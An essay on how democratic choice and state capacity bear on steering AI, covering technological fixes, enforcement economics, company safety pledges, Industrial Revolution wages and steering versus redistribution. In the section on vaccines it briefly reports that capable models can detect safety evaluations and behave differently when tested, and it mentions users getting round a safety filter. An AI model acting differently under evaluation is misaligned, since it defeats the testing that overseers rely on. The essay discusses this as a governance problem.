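# Democratic Values and State Capacity in Steering Artificial Intelligence

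## What does it mean for a state to steer a technology?

Engineers design the brakes, belts and airbags that protect passengers in a modern car, but some of that protection depends on law and inspection. Laws require manufacturers to fit seat belts, inspectors check the brakes, and police officers fine drivers who don't wear their belts.

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that engineers can make a powerful technology safer or more useful, but that this work serves the general good only when a society has decided what it wants from the technology and has a government able to carry out that decision. A country can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. It may hold fair elections but employ nobody who can check what a company reports about its products, or it may have excellent inspectors who answer to a dictator. Most of the terms used to discuss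 this are older than the current debate, and some are ambiguous.

### Technical fixes and steering

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). The best-known statement of the idea came a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). In Weinberg's view, social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, and the traditional remedy is to persuade or force them to behave differently. A technological fix either removes the problem without requiring that change or alters the problem enough to make it easier to solve. In an example Weinberg took from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, making cars safer cuts traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than teaching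 people to drive carefully. Cars can be built so that even people who insist on driving drunk survive a crash.

The essay is more cautious than the slogan. Weinberg conceded that fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and he agreed with critics that putting one into effect "requires a positive social action". Government also appears throughout the essay. Nuclear-powered desalination, which would spare dry regions from having to use less water, was a federal research programme, and Weinberg estimated that $4 billion a year of public money would build enough plants to feed more than ten million extra people annually. Somebody still has to decide on a technical fix and pay for it, but fewer people have to change their minds. President Roosevelt's decision to pursue atomic energy started the Manhattan Project, whereas no campaign could have changed the habits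 of a whole population so quickly.

Steering means deliberately changing which technologies people develop, how they design them or who benefits from them. It differs from promoting a technology, which speeds it up in whatever form it takes, and from banning it or slowing it down. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs and give the displaced drivers little in return, with a headset that makes a less skilled worker more productive by showing them how to do a complex repair step by step. A government that funds the headset, instead of subsidising all AI research alike, is steering AI rather than just promoting it.

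Economists came fairly late to the distinction between the amount of innovation and its direction. According to Ditta's summary for the Harvard Kennedy School, many used to think that markets failed in technology only by producing too little innovation, which broad subsidies and patents could fix. More recently, they have also worried about which technologies markets develop. Ditta's example is the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 American law that supports green technologies in particular because markets would not invest enough in them.

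Steering has no sharp boundary. A ban on one dangerous design can steer the technology as a whole, because it pushes engineers toward other designs. Writers also use the term differently. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) study taxes on robots, among other applications, and treat redistribution as an alternative to steering. A wider sense of the term includes rules about who benefits, such as requiring a telephone company to serve remote villages at ordinary prices.

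### What a capable state can do

In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to work through society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once, but only if the victim is at hand. In older societies, people were hard to catch once they were out of the ruler's sight. A modern tax office cannot order executions, but it can assess incomes at source from Alaska to Florida, which no state could do before about 1850.

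Since either kind of power can be strong or weak, Mann arrived at four types of state.

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial (Rome, ancient Egypt) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

The top right-hand cell is the one that matters for democratic steering. Mann described such a state as unable to set its own goals; its machinery enforces goals set by groups in society. A democracy can also get a great deal done without despotic power. Mann judged that Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than either Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did.

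Mann adds two less comforting qualifications. First, as a state becomes more able to reach into daily life, it makes more rules, and its officials become more likely to use despotic power against individuals and marginal groups. (The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the condition in which state and society are both strong and check each other.) Second, capitalist democracies are strong against individuals but, by historical standards, feeble against dominant groups, which is a problem if a few very rich companies own the technology to be steered.

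State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is close to Mann's infrastructural power. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, trace it to three main resources: money, skilled officials and information about the society they govern. They treat reach, the ability to act far from the capital as well as in it, as largely a matter of information. Steering a technology also takes legal authority, such as the power to enter a laboratory or withdraw a product. Strength in one of these does not easily make up for weakness in another. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give the example of Basel II, international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators had the legal authority and received the documents, but they lacked the technical skill to judge whether the models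 did what the banks claimed. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

Measuring capacity is harder than listing its parts. Lindvall and Teorell define it as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the government intends. Nobody can observe that link directly, because nobody can see what people would have done without the policy, so they propose measuring the state's resources instead. They reason that a state with no information cannot make good use of its money, and therefore multiply the resources together. Multiplying can rank states differently from averaging. If one state scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information, and another scores 0.5 on all three, the first has the higher average (0.63 to 0.5) but the second has the higher product (0.125 to 0.081).

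In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) estimated state capacity as a single quantity for most of the world's states, year by year, from 1960 to 2015. Their statistical model combined many indicators of a state's ability to raise revenue, keep control by force, and administer. They avoided judging states by results such as low crime or good schools, because a government that chooses not to act would then look the same as one that cannot.

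Indices also differ in what they measure. Around 2009, Belarus had firm control over its population but a biased, corrupt bureaucracy. It scored well on measures that emphasize order and control, and poorly on measures of corruption and impartiality. No general score can establish whether a country can govern AI, because a state may collect taxes well and still employ nobody who can test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

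### Democratic values, alignment and transformative AI

"Democratic values" covers two things that are easy to confuse. One is fair procedures for collective decisions, including votes, rights, courts, and reasons given in public. The other is the aims that people choose through those procedures, such as cheaper medicine or secure work. A fair vote doesn't guarantee a sensible aim, which a dictator could also impose.

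Neither is the same as capacity, though people dispute how procedure and capacity affect each other. In *Rethinking State Capacity*, Vaheesan and Callaci disagree with writers such as Ezra Klein, who blame environmental reviews and local planning approvals for the American government's failure to build things. They reply that California's high-speed railway has suffered mainly from too little money and experience of building such lines. They add that state capacity "is not inherently good", since it depends on what the state does and how. The railway is a single case and can hardly settle the general question, but one can accept that capacity is not inherently good without taking a side on how procedure affects it.

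Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides this into a technical problem, finding algorithms that hold a system to given norms, and a normative problem, deciding which norms those should be. Solving only the technical problem would be a technical fix in roughly Weinberg's sense, and it would leave the normative problem unsolved. A perfectly aligned debt-collection system would pursue debtors just as its owner wished, whether or not the public approved. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) makes the general point that a system can faithfully carry out its operator's intentions and still deepen inequality or undermine democratic norms.

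Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes a similar 2016 definition by the philanthropic grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. It also gives a stricter one, under which machines can do every economically valuable task unaided and better than people, and so could replace human labour altogether. The case for steering depends only on the looser definition, because a badly chosen aim for a technology on the scale of the steam engine would already do serious harm.

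### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. Technical fixes do not spread by themselves, and they do not point at the general good by themselves.
2. Someone must therefore choose the aims.
3. Carrying out the choice takes state capacity.
4. The nation state is the main body that combines such capacity with a claim to legitimacy, that is, to a right to decide on everyone's behalf.

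So technical fixes serve the general good only where a society has chosen its aims and has a state able to pursue them. A democracy that meets both conditions may still steer technology badly. If the first premise is false, the others matter little, but if only the fourth is false, most of the argument still holds with some other body in place of the state.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use historical evidence to defend the first premise. On AI, Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) objects that leading companies acknowledge catastrophic risks but present them mostly as problems of technical alignment, whose solution would also make the companies enormously rich and powerful. An alignment researcher commenting on the paper protested that practically everyone in the field also talks about governance and competitive races, and asked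 whom Casper was arguing against. The question is fair, since the premise's real opponents are more likely to be people who trust markets to direct invention once there is enough of it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers climate change as a counterexample, since the world still burns fossil fuel even though renewable energy is already cheaper. This example is weaker than it looks, because a low price is a strong reason for a technology to spread, though not always fast enough.

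As worded, the second premise requires only that someone choose, and experts could do that. Weinberg leaned toward experts. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes a scheme in which government-assigned teams of engineers would take on social problems, and reports his mixed feelings about letting the public join in. A democratic conclusion needs a further premise, that the people who will live with a technology should have a say in its aims. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues for this in her book *AI Needs You*. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports it with the histories of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph, in which self-policing by experts was never enough. The rival view is that experts should settle the norms, an approach that *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment*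 calls "epistocratic". The paper also warns that methods which claim to be democratic may be so in name only, depending on how they turn people's answers into rules.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) offers a precedent for the third premise. In the early twentieth century, new technology created problems that a legislature could not handle alone, and specialised administrative agencies grew up to deal with them. Those who would leave inspection to private firms reject the premise, or at least its reference to the state. The same paper suggests that AI systems might one day govern better than agencies staffed by people, which would change what capacity consists of but not remove the need for it.

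The fourth premise is the most widely disputed. Engin and colleagues defend it by arguing that the state is the only current candidate that combines a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity, though they leave open whether it will remain the right body. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes governing AI as a global commons because its harms and benefits cross borders. *Positive Alignment* (2026) instead favours letting communities write their own policies for the AI systems they use. It accepts that some central direction may work for keeping AI safe, but not for deciding what it means for people to flourish.

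## Why might a technical fix fail without rules and enforcement?

Suppose an AI company builds a filter that stops a chatbot from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Other companies may still decide that it costs too much, because a firm pays for safety while other people get most of the benefit. This is the adoption gap. There is also an aim gap, because a filter blocks whatever its owner chooses, and good engineering doesn't determine what that should be. Finally, there is an upkeep gap, because safety depends on use, monitoring and repair after release. A filter that worked in March may be useless by June because people have found a way round it and nobody has checked.

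Without rules and enforcement, a technical fix may not spread, and even if it does, it may not serve the general good. These problems need separate treatment because a fine can make every company install a filter without making anyone choose wisely what it blocks.

### Why firms leave good safeguards unused

The adoption gap is an example of what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a developer $5 million, saves it $1 million, perhaps in complaint handling, and spares other people $40 million of harm. Society would gain $36 million overall, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it doesn't adopt the safeguard.

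Now let the law impose a fine F on any developer that goes without the safeguard, and let p be the probability that inspectors catch one that does. A developer that skips the safeguard can expect to pay pF on average, and it also misses the $1 million saving. If it cares only about money, it will adopt the safeguard when (in millions)

pF + 1 ≥ 5.

The expected fine, p × F, therefore has to reach $4 million. If the chance of being caught, p, is 0.2, a fine, F, of $20 million is enough. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must be $40 million, and if they catch one in a hundred, $400 million. A legislature can quickly raise the fine by changing the law, but p depends on state capacity, because inspectors have to get into the company, understand what they find and notice that the safeguard is missing.

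Actual fines can be much smaller. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The state's law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), though what counts as a violation is unclear. In the example, one such fine would not change the developer's decision even if inspectors caught every offender, because 1 + 1 is less than 5. Fining developers for breaking commitments they wrote themselves also gives them a reason to commit to little.

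The calculation leaves out pressures other than fines that push firms toward safety. Suppose a developer would lose $20 million of business if customers found it cutting corners. That loss works like a $20 million fine and has the same weakness, since customers have to find out. Journalists and outside researchers can tell them, so p does not depend on the state alone. If victims could recover their full $40 million in court, a one-in-ten chance of a successful lawsuit would be enough, but they would have to trace the harm to one company's model. Insurers can charge less to firms that have the safeguard, and may send their own inspectors, but they have little reason to do either unless the firm could otherwise owe somebody money.

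Enforcement is also harder when a developer can't pay the full fine. A developer with only $15 million and a 10% chance of being caught expects to lose at most $1.5 million, so raising the fine above $15 million would not deter it any more. Inspectors would instead have to catch about 27% of offenders to deter it.

The fine needed also depends on what competitors do. Suppose $3 million of the safeguard's $5 million cost is business the developer would lose to competitors who skip it. If the developer trusts that the law will bind them too, its cost falls to $2 million, and an expected fine of $1 million is enough.

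In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) describes an extreme case in which a system would earn its owner $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner would disregard almost all of them. If everybody died, no fine or lawsuit could make the owner pay. Krueger also expects some safety measures to remain expensive. People take weeks to discuss results and make a decision that a machine could make in milliseconds, so a company that keeps people in charge of each step will fall behind one that doesn't.

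### Whom should the system obey?

In September 2023 the British government announced a summit on AI safety while hiring technical experts for a new Frontier AI Taskforce. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data systems, agreed that the government needed such experts. But one aim of the summit was to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions". In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they asked whose values and intentions those were, a question that technical training does not equip anyone to answer.

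Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average man, which left women at greater risk. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, routinely missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. Better engineering could fix these problems, but only after someone had noticed whom the designs left out and decided that it mattered.

Krueger treats the aim gap as a question of power. If AI systems obey their users, everyone becomes far more capable at once, and many people will exploit flaws in laws and customs that they are not clever enough to exploit now. If the systems obey their developers, a few company heads gain that power instead. He asks his audience to imagine that everybody wakes up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, or that only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wakes up a million times smarter. Existing institutions were not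 built for either case, though he allows that people might adapt to the first if it happened smoothly enough.

Casper argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if complex effects across society caused no catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which has hardly any alignment problem left. Reactors produce electricity and bombs destroy cities when the people who control them want that. The lasting danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. Casper adds that better alignment could even increase some risks, because a system that follows instructions reliably is also more useful to someone malicious.

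The example of nuclear weapons shows that a technology can be dangerous even when it does what its users intend. The example fits less well with Casper's proposed remedy, because governments own these weapons and the remedy includes building up government capacity.

### Safety after release

Stelling and colleagues point out that a safeguard can become inadequate even when the model has not changed, because users build better tools around the model or find new ways to attack it. They want developers to keep verifying their safeguards throughout a model's life. This is even harder for a company that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because the company cannot recall the copies.

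Krueger dislikes the term "alignment tax" because it suggests that a developer can pay once and then own an aligned system, when many of the costs lie in finding out whether the system is safe. He also describes a "ditch of danger" that developers face as alignment improves. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. Once the system can do valuable work, the temptation to release it becomes very strong, even though it still makes mistakes that its developers don't understand. If Krueger is right, partial success in alignment makes supervision more necessary, and inspections done only before release would be very unlikely to catch what goes wrong later.

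### Why vaccines succeed where other fixes struggle

Some technical fixes succeed even where institutions work badly. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008 for predicting which ones will. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they contrasted vaccination with the teaching of reading. Vaccination has succeeded in the United States despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system", whereas no method of teaching children to read has won lasting acceptance. Their rules are roughly these:

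1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost all the important variables in preventing a disease.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

When a technology meets these conditions, doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate around it without first resolving their other disagreements.

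Sarewitz returned to the subject in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021), where he called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar". The benefit of a mask depends on its material, where and how people wear it, and how close they stand to one another, and a century of study has done little to reduce the uncertainty. Even vaccines depended on decisions about funding and distribution. The American government subsidised their development and guaranteed a market for them. Stanford's medical centre then placed nearly all its resident doctors, many of whom were treating COVID patients, behind senior colleagues in the queue who weren't exposed to the disease, and hospital leaders blamed an algorithm.

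Alignment, meaning training a model to follow its developer's intentions, directly addresses harm from models that pursue something else, but it does little about harm from the people who give the instructions.

Testing is a greater weakness, because testers have to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in a test, whereas doctors can count how many vaccinated people fall ill. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI, notes that the most capable models can detect safety evaluations with high accuracy.

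Developers share some standard methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. But on the risk that people lose control of AI, Stelling and colleagues found that companies' frameworks typically describe open research directions. Narrower safeguards fit the rules better. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens has a specific purpose, and testers can count its failures.

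Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard device to improve. The paper proposes using the rules to screen out unpromising research. Experts would score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule would make the combined score zero. A screen that strict might well have rejected Volta's battery. Alignment scores low on the rules, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but not to stop funding it.

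### Safeguards that nobody has invented yet

The alignment researcher who asked whom Casper was arguing against also made a stronger objection, using the example of biosafety level 4 laboratories, the most secure kind, which handle the deadliest pathogens. Engineers had to invent their equipment and procedures before any law could require them. Some scientists still do dangerous work in less secure laboratories, but that doesn't make inventing the better ones a waste of time. The researcher would have one group make such laboratories as cheap and easy to use as possible and another campaign for their use.

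Casper replied that alignment solutions should exist, and that the complaint was about how much attention frontier companies give them. Part of the disagreement is factual. Casper thinks alignment methods are more likely than not already good enough, while the researcher expects alignment to become much harder as AI changes.

The researcher's point about cost also applies to the example of the $5 million safeguard. If engineers cut its price to $1 million, the developer breaks even without fines or inspectors. At $2 million, a fine is still needed, but the expected fine has to reach only $1 million instead of $4 million. Engineers can therefore shrink the adoption gap, and sometimes close it, without waiting for a legislature to act.

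Some safeguards also improve the product. Training on human ratings came partly out of alignment research, and companies now use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for. Some researchers therefore speak of a negative alignment tax. Krueger thinks this overlooks other costs, such as keeping people involved in decisions and establishing that a system is safe. Commercial demand gives companies a reason to work on alignment only where customers notice the benefit, and a product can satisfy its customers well before it is safe for everyone else.

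Another commenter on Casper's paper took the more radical view that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter. On this view, far more capable AI will make most present worries about institutions obsolete, and the difficult period will last a few decades at most. That may be true, but it is little help during those decades. It also assumes that the new systems will work for the public, which the aim gap leaves uncertain.

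### What companies did with their promises

AI companies' record on their public safety promises is evidence of how far reputation and good intentions can go without enforcement. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which had only just signed, scored 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

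A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and some hardly develop models at all. The larger problem is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could not tell whether they had changed anything the companies did.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The standard is strict for a young industry, and the scores don't measure how the companies behave. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the shortfall. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like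 pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which would allow all the companies to lower their standards together.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up one of the best-known safety promises, and its reasons illustrate the adoption gap. Its policy had implied since 2023 that it would pause development if it could not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that if it slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

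Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted much of it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, and they thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and they thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. But Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments.

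The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Krueger sat on the grading panel, so the grades are hardly neutral. The retreat from pause pledges is easier to check than the grades, and Anthropic openly defends its own retreat. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* offers a simple explanation, which is that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety.

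Voluntary promises have still been useful. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislature can more easily require something that several companies already claim to do.

The newest promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and planned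 a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, called the pact in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but found that it left questions unanswered. The pact addresses a fault in the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring. In terms of the earlier formula, auditors can raise p, but the pact sets no F. If an auditor finds that a company has broken its word, the penalty will depend on how customers, investors and the White House react, and they can react only to what they learn. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that by 6 December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month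 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

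## Would markets steer AI toward the general good by themselves?

The auditors that AI companies agreed to hire in 2026 will check whether those companies control their systems. Their job doesn't include judging whether a company should have built a different product. Many economists would leave that judgment to the market, since customers pay for what they find useful and a company that misjudges them loses money. If the market guides companies well enough, a government that wants AI to serve the general good has much less to do.

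### How profit gives invention a direction

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, takes a middle position. He assumes that competing firms and scientists are better than officials at trying new methods, and cites many failed attempts by governments to pick winning technologies. But firms do research where they expect profit, and profit can differ from social value in predictable ways.

Pollution is a familiar example of how markets can fail to steer technology toward the general good. Another is the effect of markups, the gap between a product's price and what it costs to make. The melanoma drug Yervoy went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. Preventive medicine tends to have lower markups, so it attracts less research than its benefits would justify. A technology's early lead can also last, because each advance makes the next one easier.

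Market distortions can also make automation profitable for a firm but wasteful for society. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour, but the best alternative use of that worker's time is worth only $20. A machine that does the job for $25 an hour saves the firm $5. But society spends $25 to free an hour of work worth $20, so it is $5 worse off. Acemoglu concentrates on distortions like markups and pollution because economists can measure them. A government can tax carbon without predicting which engine will succeed.

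Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They imagine different tools for maintaining aircraft. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through the work, while another helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults. Both might keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable. Managers may prefer the first even if it is less productive, because replacing well-paid workers moves money from wages to profits. Korinek and Stiglitz found the same incentive in a 2021 version of their model, wherever workers have some market power.

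Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology, common among AI researchers, whose highest goal is to build machines that can outdo people at everything. They cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Their broader claim, that firms are neglecting tools that would help workers, rests on what they call an "informal assessment".

### Spinners and weavers

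Acemoglu and Johnson made the historical case for steering in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue against the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that any technology that raises output per worker will also raise wages. In their account, workers shared the gains when the technology created new tasks or increased hiring in related trades, and when workers had enough power to claim a share.

Higher productivity can fail to raise wages because employers set wages by what one more worker would add, which may be much less than the average worker produces. Suppose ten people in a workshop weave 100 yards of cloth a day, and a machine then lets four people weave 120. Output per worker triples, from 10 yards to 30, but the owner may have no reason to hire a fifth weaver at any decent wage.

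The main evidence comes from the British cotton industry. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by the mid-1790s. The supply of cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and many former spinners became hand-loom weavers, who worked at home and earned good money. Automation helped workers in this case because jobs were available in a related trade.

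Then machines reached weaving. Hand-loom weavers' average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers' stayed at around 120. Adjusted for prices, the weavers' income had fallen by more than half. No other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to absorb them. The Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) adds that some weavers probably turned down better-paid factory jobs because of dreadful conditions and the loss of independence.

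The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. The weavers had little power to defend themselves. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force, an event now known as the Peterloo Massacre.

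### What historians dispute

The weavers' wages collapsed, but the power loom may not have caused all of the fall. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures, Britain had only 14,150 power looms in 1820, against some 240,000 hand-loom weavers. Most of the fall in wages had already happened by then. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had more than doubled since 1788. Overcrowding probably caused a good part of the early decline, and machines probably played a larger part in the hardship that followed.

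How far the rest of the working class suffered is much more contentious. In *Live Long and Prosper*, a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Loungani (2023) summarises its claim that new machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years". Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, had already offered a different explanation, that there was not much to share. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by only 15.9%, and real earnings rose by 11.6%. The population was also growing three times as fast as before, which, going by earlier experience, should have cut wages by about a quarter.

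Crafts also disputes an estimate by the historian Robert Allen, on which much of the pessimistic account relies. In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, whereas in Crafts's it rose to 60.2%. They differ largely because Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusted them for the price of what Britain produced, which is the right measure for dividing up national income. Cotton cloth became far cheaper, but much of it went abroad, so British workers' living costs fell less than the price of their output. Profits did rise, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

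Other estimates are even more favourable. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day-labourer worked. Their figures imply that real earnings rose by 35% between 1780 and 1840, compared with 12% in the series that many historians use. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their series, and his own argument doesn't depend on it. In the Cato Institute's *Power and Progress*, a hostile review of the book, an economic historian objects that people worked long hours in fields and workshops well before there were factories.

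Crafts's figures weaken the claim that industrialisation impoverished labour as a whole, but they are national averages and don't show the weavers' losses. AI could likewise ruin the workers in one large occupation even if labour's share of national income held steady.

The evidence on bargaining power is weaker than the evidence on wages. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own dating, general wages probably began to rise in the 1830s, decades before most working men could vote. Parliament lifted its ban on unions in 1824 and began sending inspectors into textile factories in 1833, but railways were also creating new kinds of work around then. British history alone can't show how much of the rise in wages came from workers' bargaining power rather than new jobs.

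### Steering or redistributing afterwards

Even if firms choose a technology that hurts workers, a government could let them go ahead, tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz ask when it would do better to change the technology itself. They imagine a planner who chooses a technology, A, to maximise a weighted sum of everybody's well-being:

W = Σ θᵢ uᵢ(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is what person i consumes, uᵢ is the well-being this brings, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives that person. Firms maximise profit, which is the value of their output minus what they pay for labour, capital and other inputs. In a competitive economy, this leads them to choose the technology that produces the most output. If the planner can move money between people at no cost, she chooses the same technology and then shares out the proceeds, so she has no reason to steer firms toward a different one.

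Real transfers do cost something. People avoid taxes or work less, and somebody has to run the system. The Korinek and Stiglitz version of May 2025 represents this cost by a function φ(T), where T is the amount a person pays in tax. The planner's best technology then satisfies

∂F/∂A = Σ φ′(Tᵢ) × ∂yᵢ/∂A

The left-hand side is the extra output from pushing the technology a little further. On the right, yᵢ is person i's income before tax, and φ′(Tᵢ) is what the economy loses when that person's tax goes up by a dollar. If transfers are free, the right-hand side is zero and the planner maximizes output. If the technology shifts income toward people whom the government must then tax at great cost, the planner stops before output reaches its maximum. Steering is better than redistribution when the output it gives up is smaller than the loss from taxation it avoids.

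For example, suppose that design A of an AI system gives its owners 16 units of income and costs workers 6, while design B gives owners 3 and workers 5. Firms choose A, which pays owners more and also produces more total income, 10 units against 8.

| | Owners | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | +16 | −6 |
| Design B | +3 | +5 |
| Design A with transfers, nothing lost | +5 | +5 |
| Design A with transfers, 20% lost | +2.25 | +5 |

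Bringing workers under A up to the 5 units they would have had under B takes 11 units. If nothing is lost in the transfer, owners keep 5, so A with transfers beats B. If a fraction x is lost, owners have to hand over 11/(1 − x) for workers to receive 11. Once x exceeds 2/13, or about 15%, owners keep less than the 3 they would have had under B, so B is at least as good for workers and better for owners. Above about 31%, even the owners' whole gain is too small to bring workers up to 5.

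The advantage can be small, though. With 20% lost, B leaves owners only 0.75 units better off than A with transfers. A steering programme that cost more than that to run, or that picked a slightly worse design than B, would do more harm than good. A government that taxes efficiently also has less need to steer, so state capacity matters for both transfers and steering.

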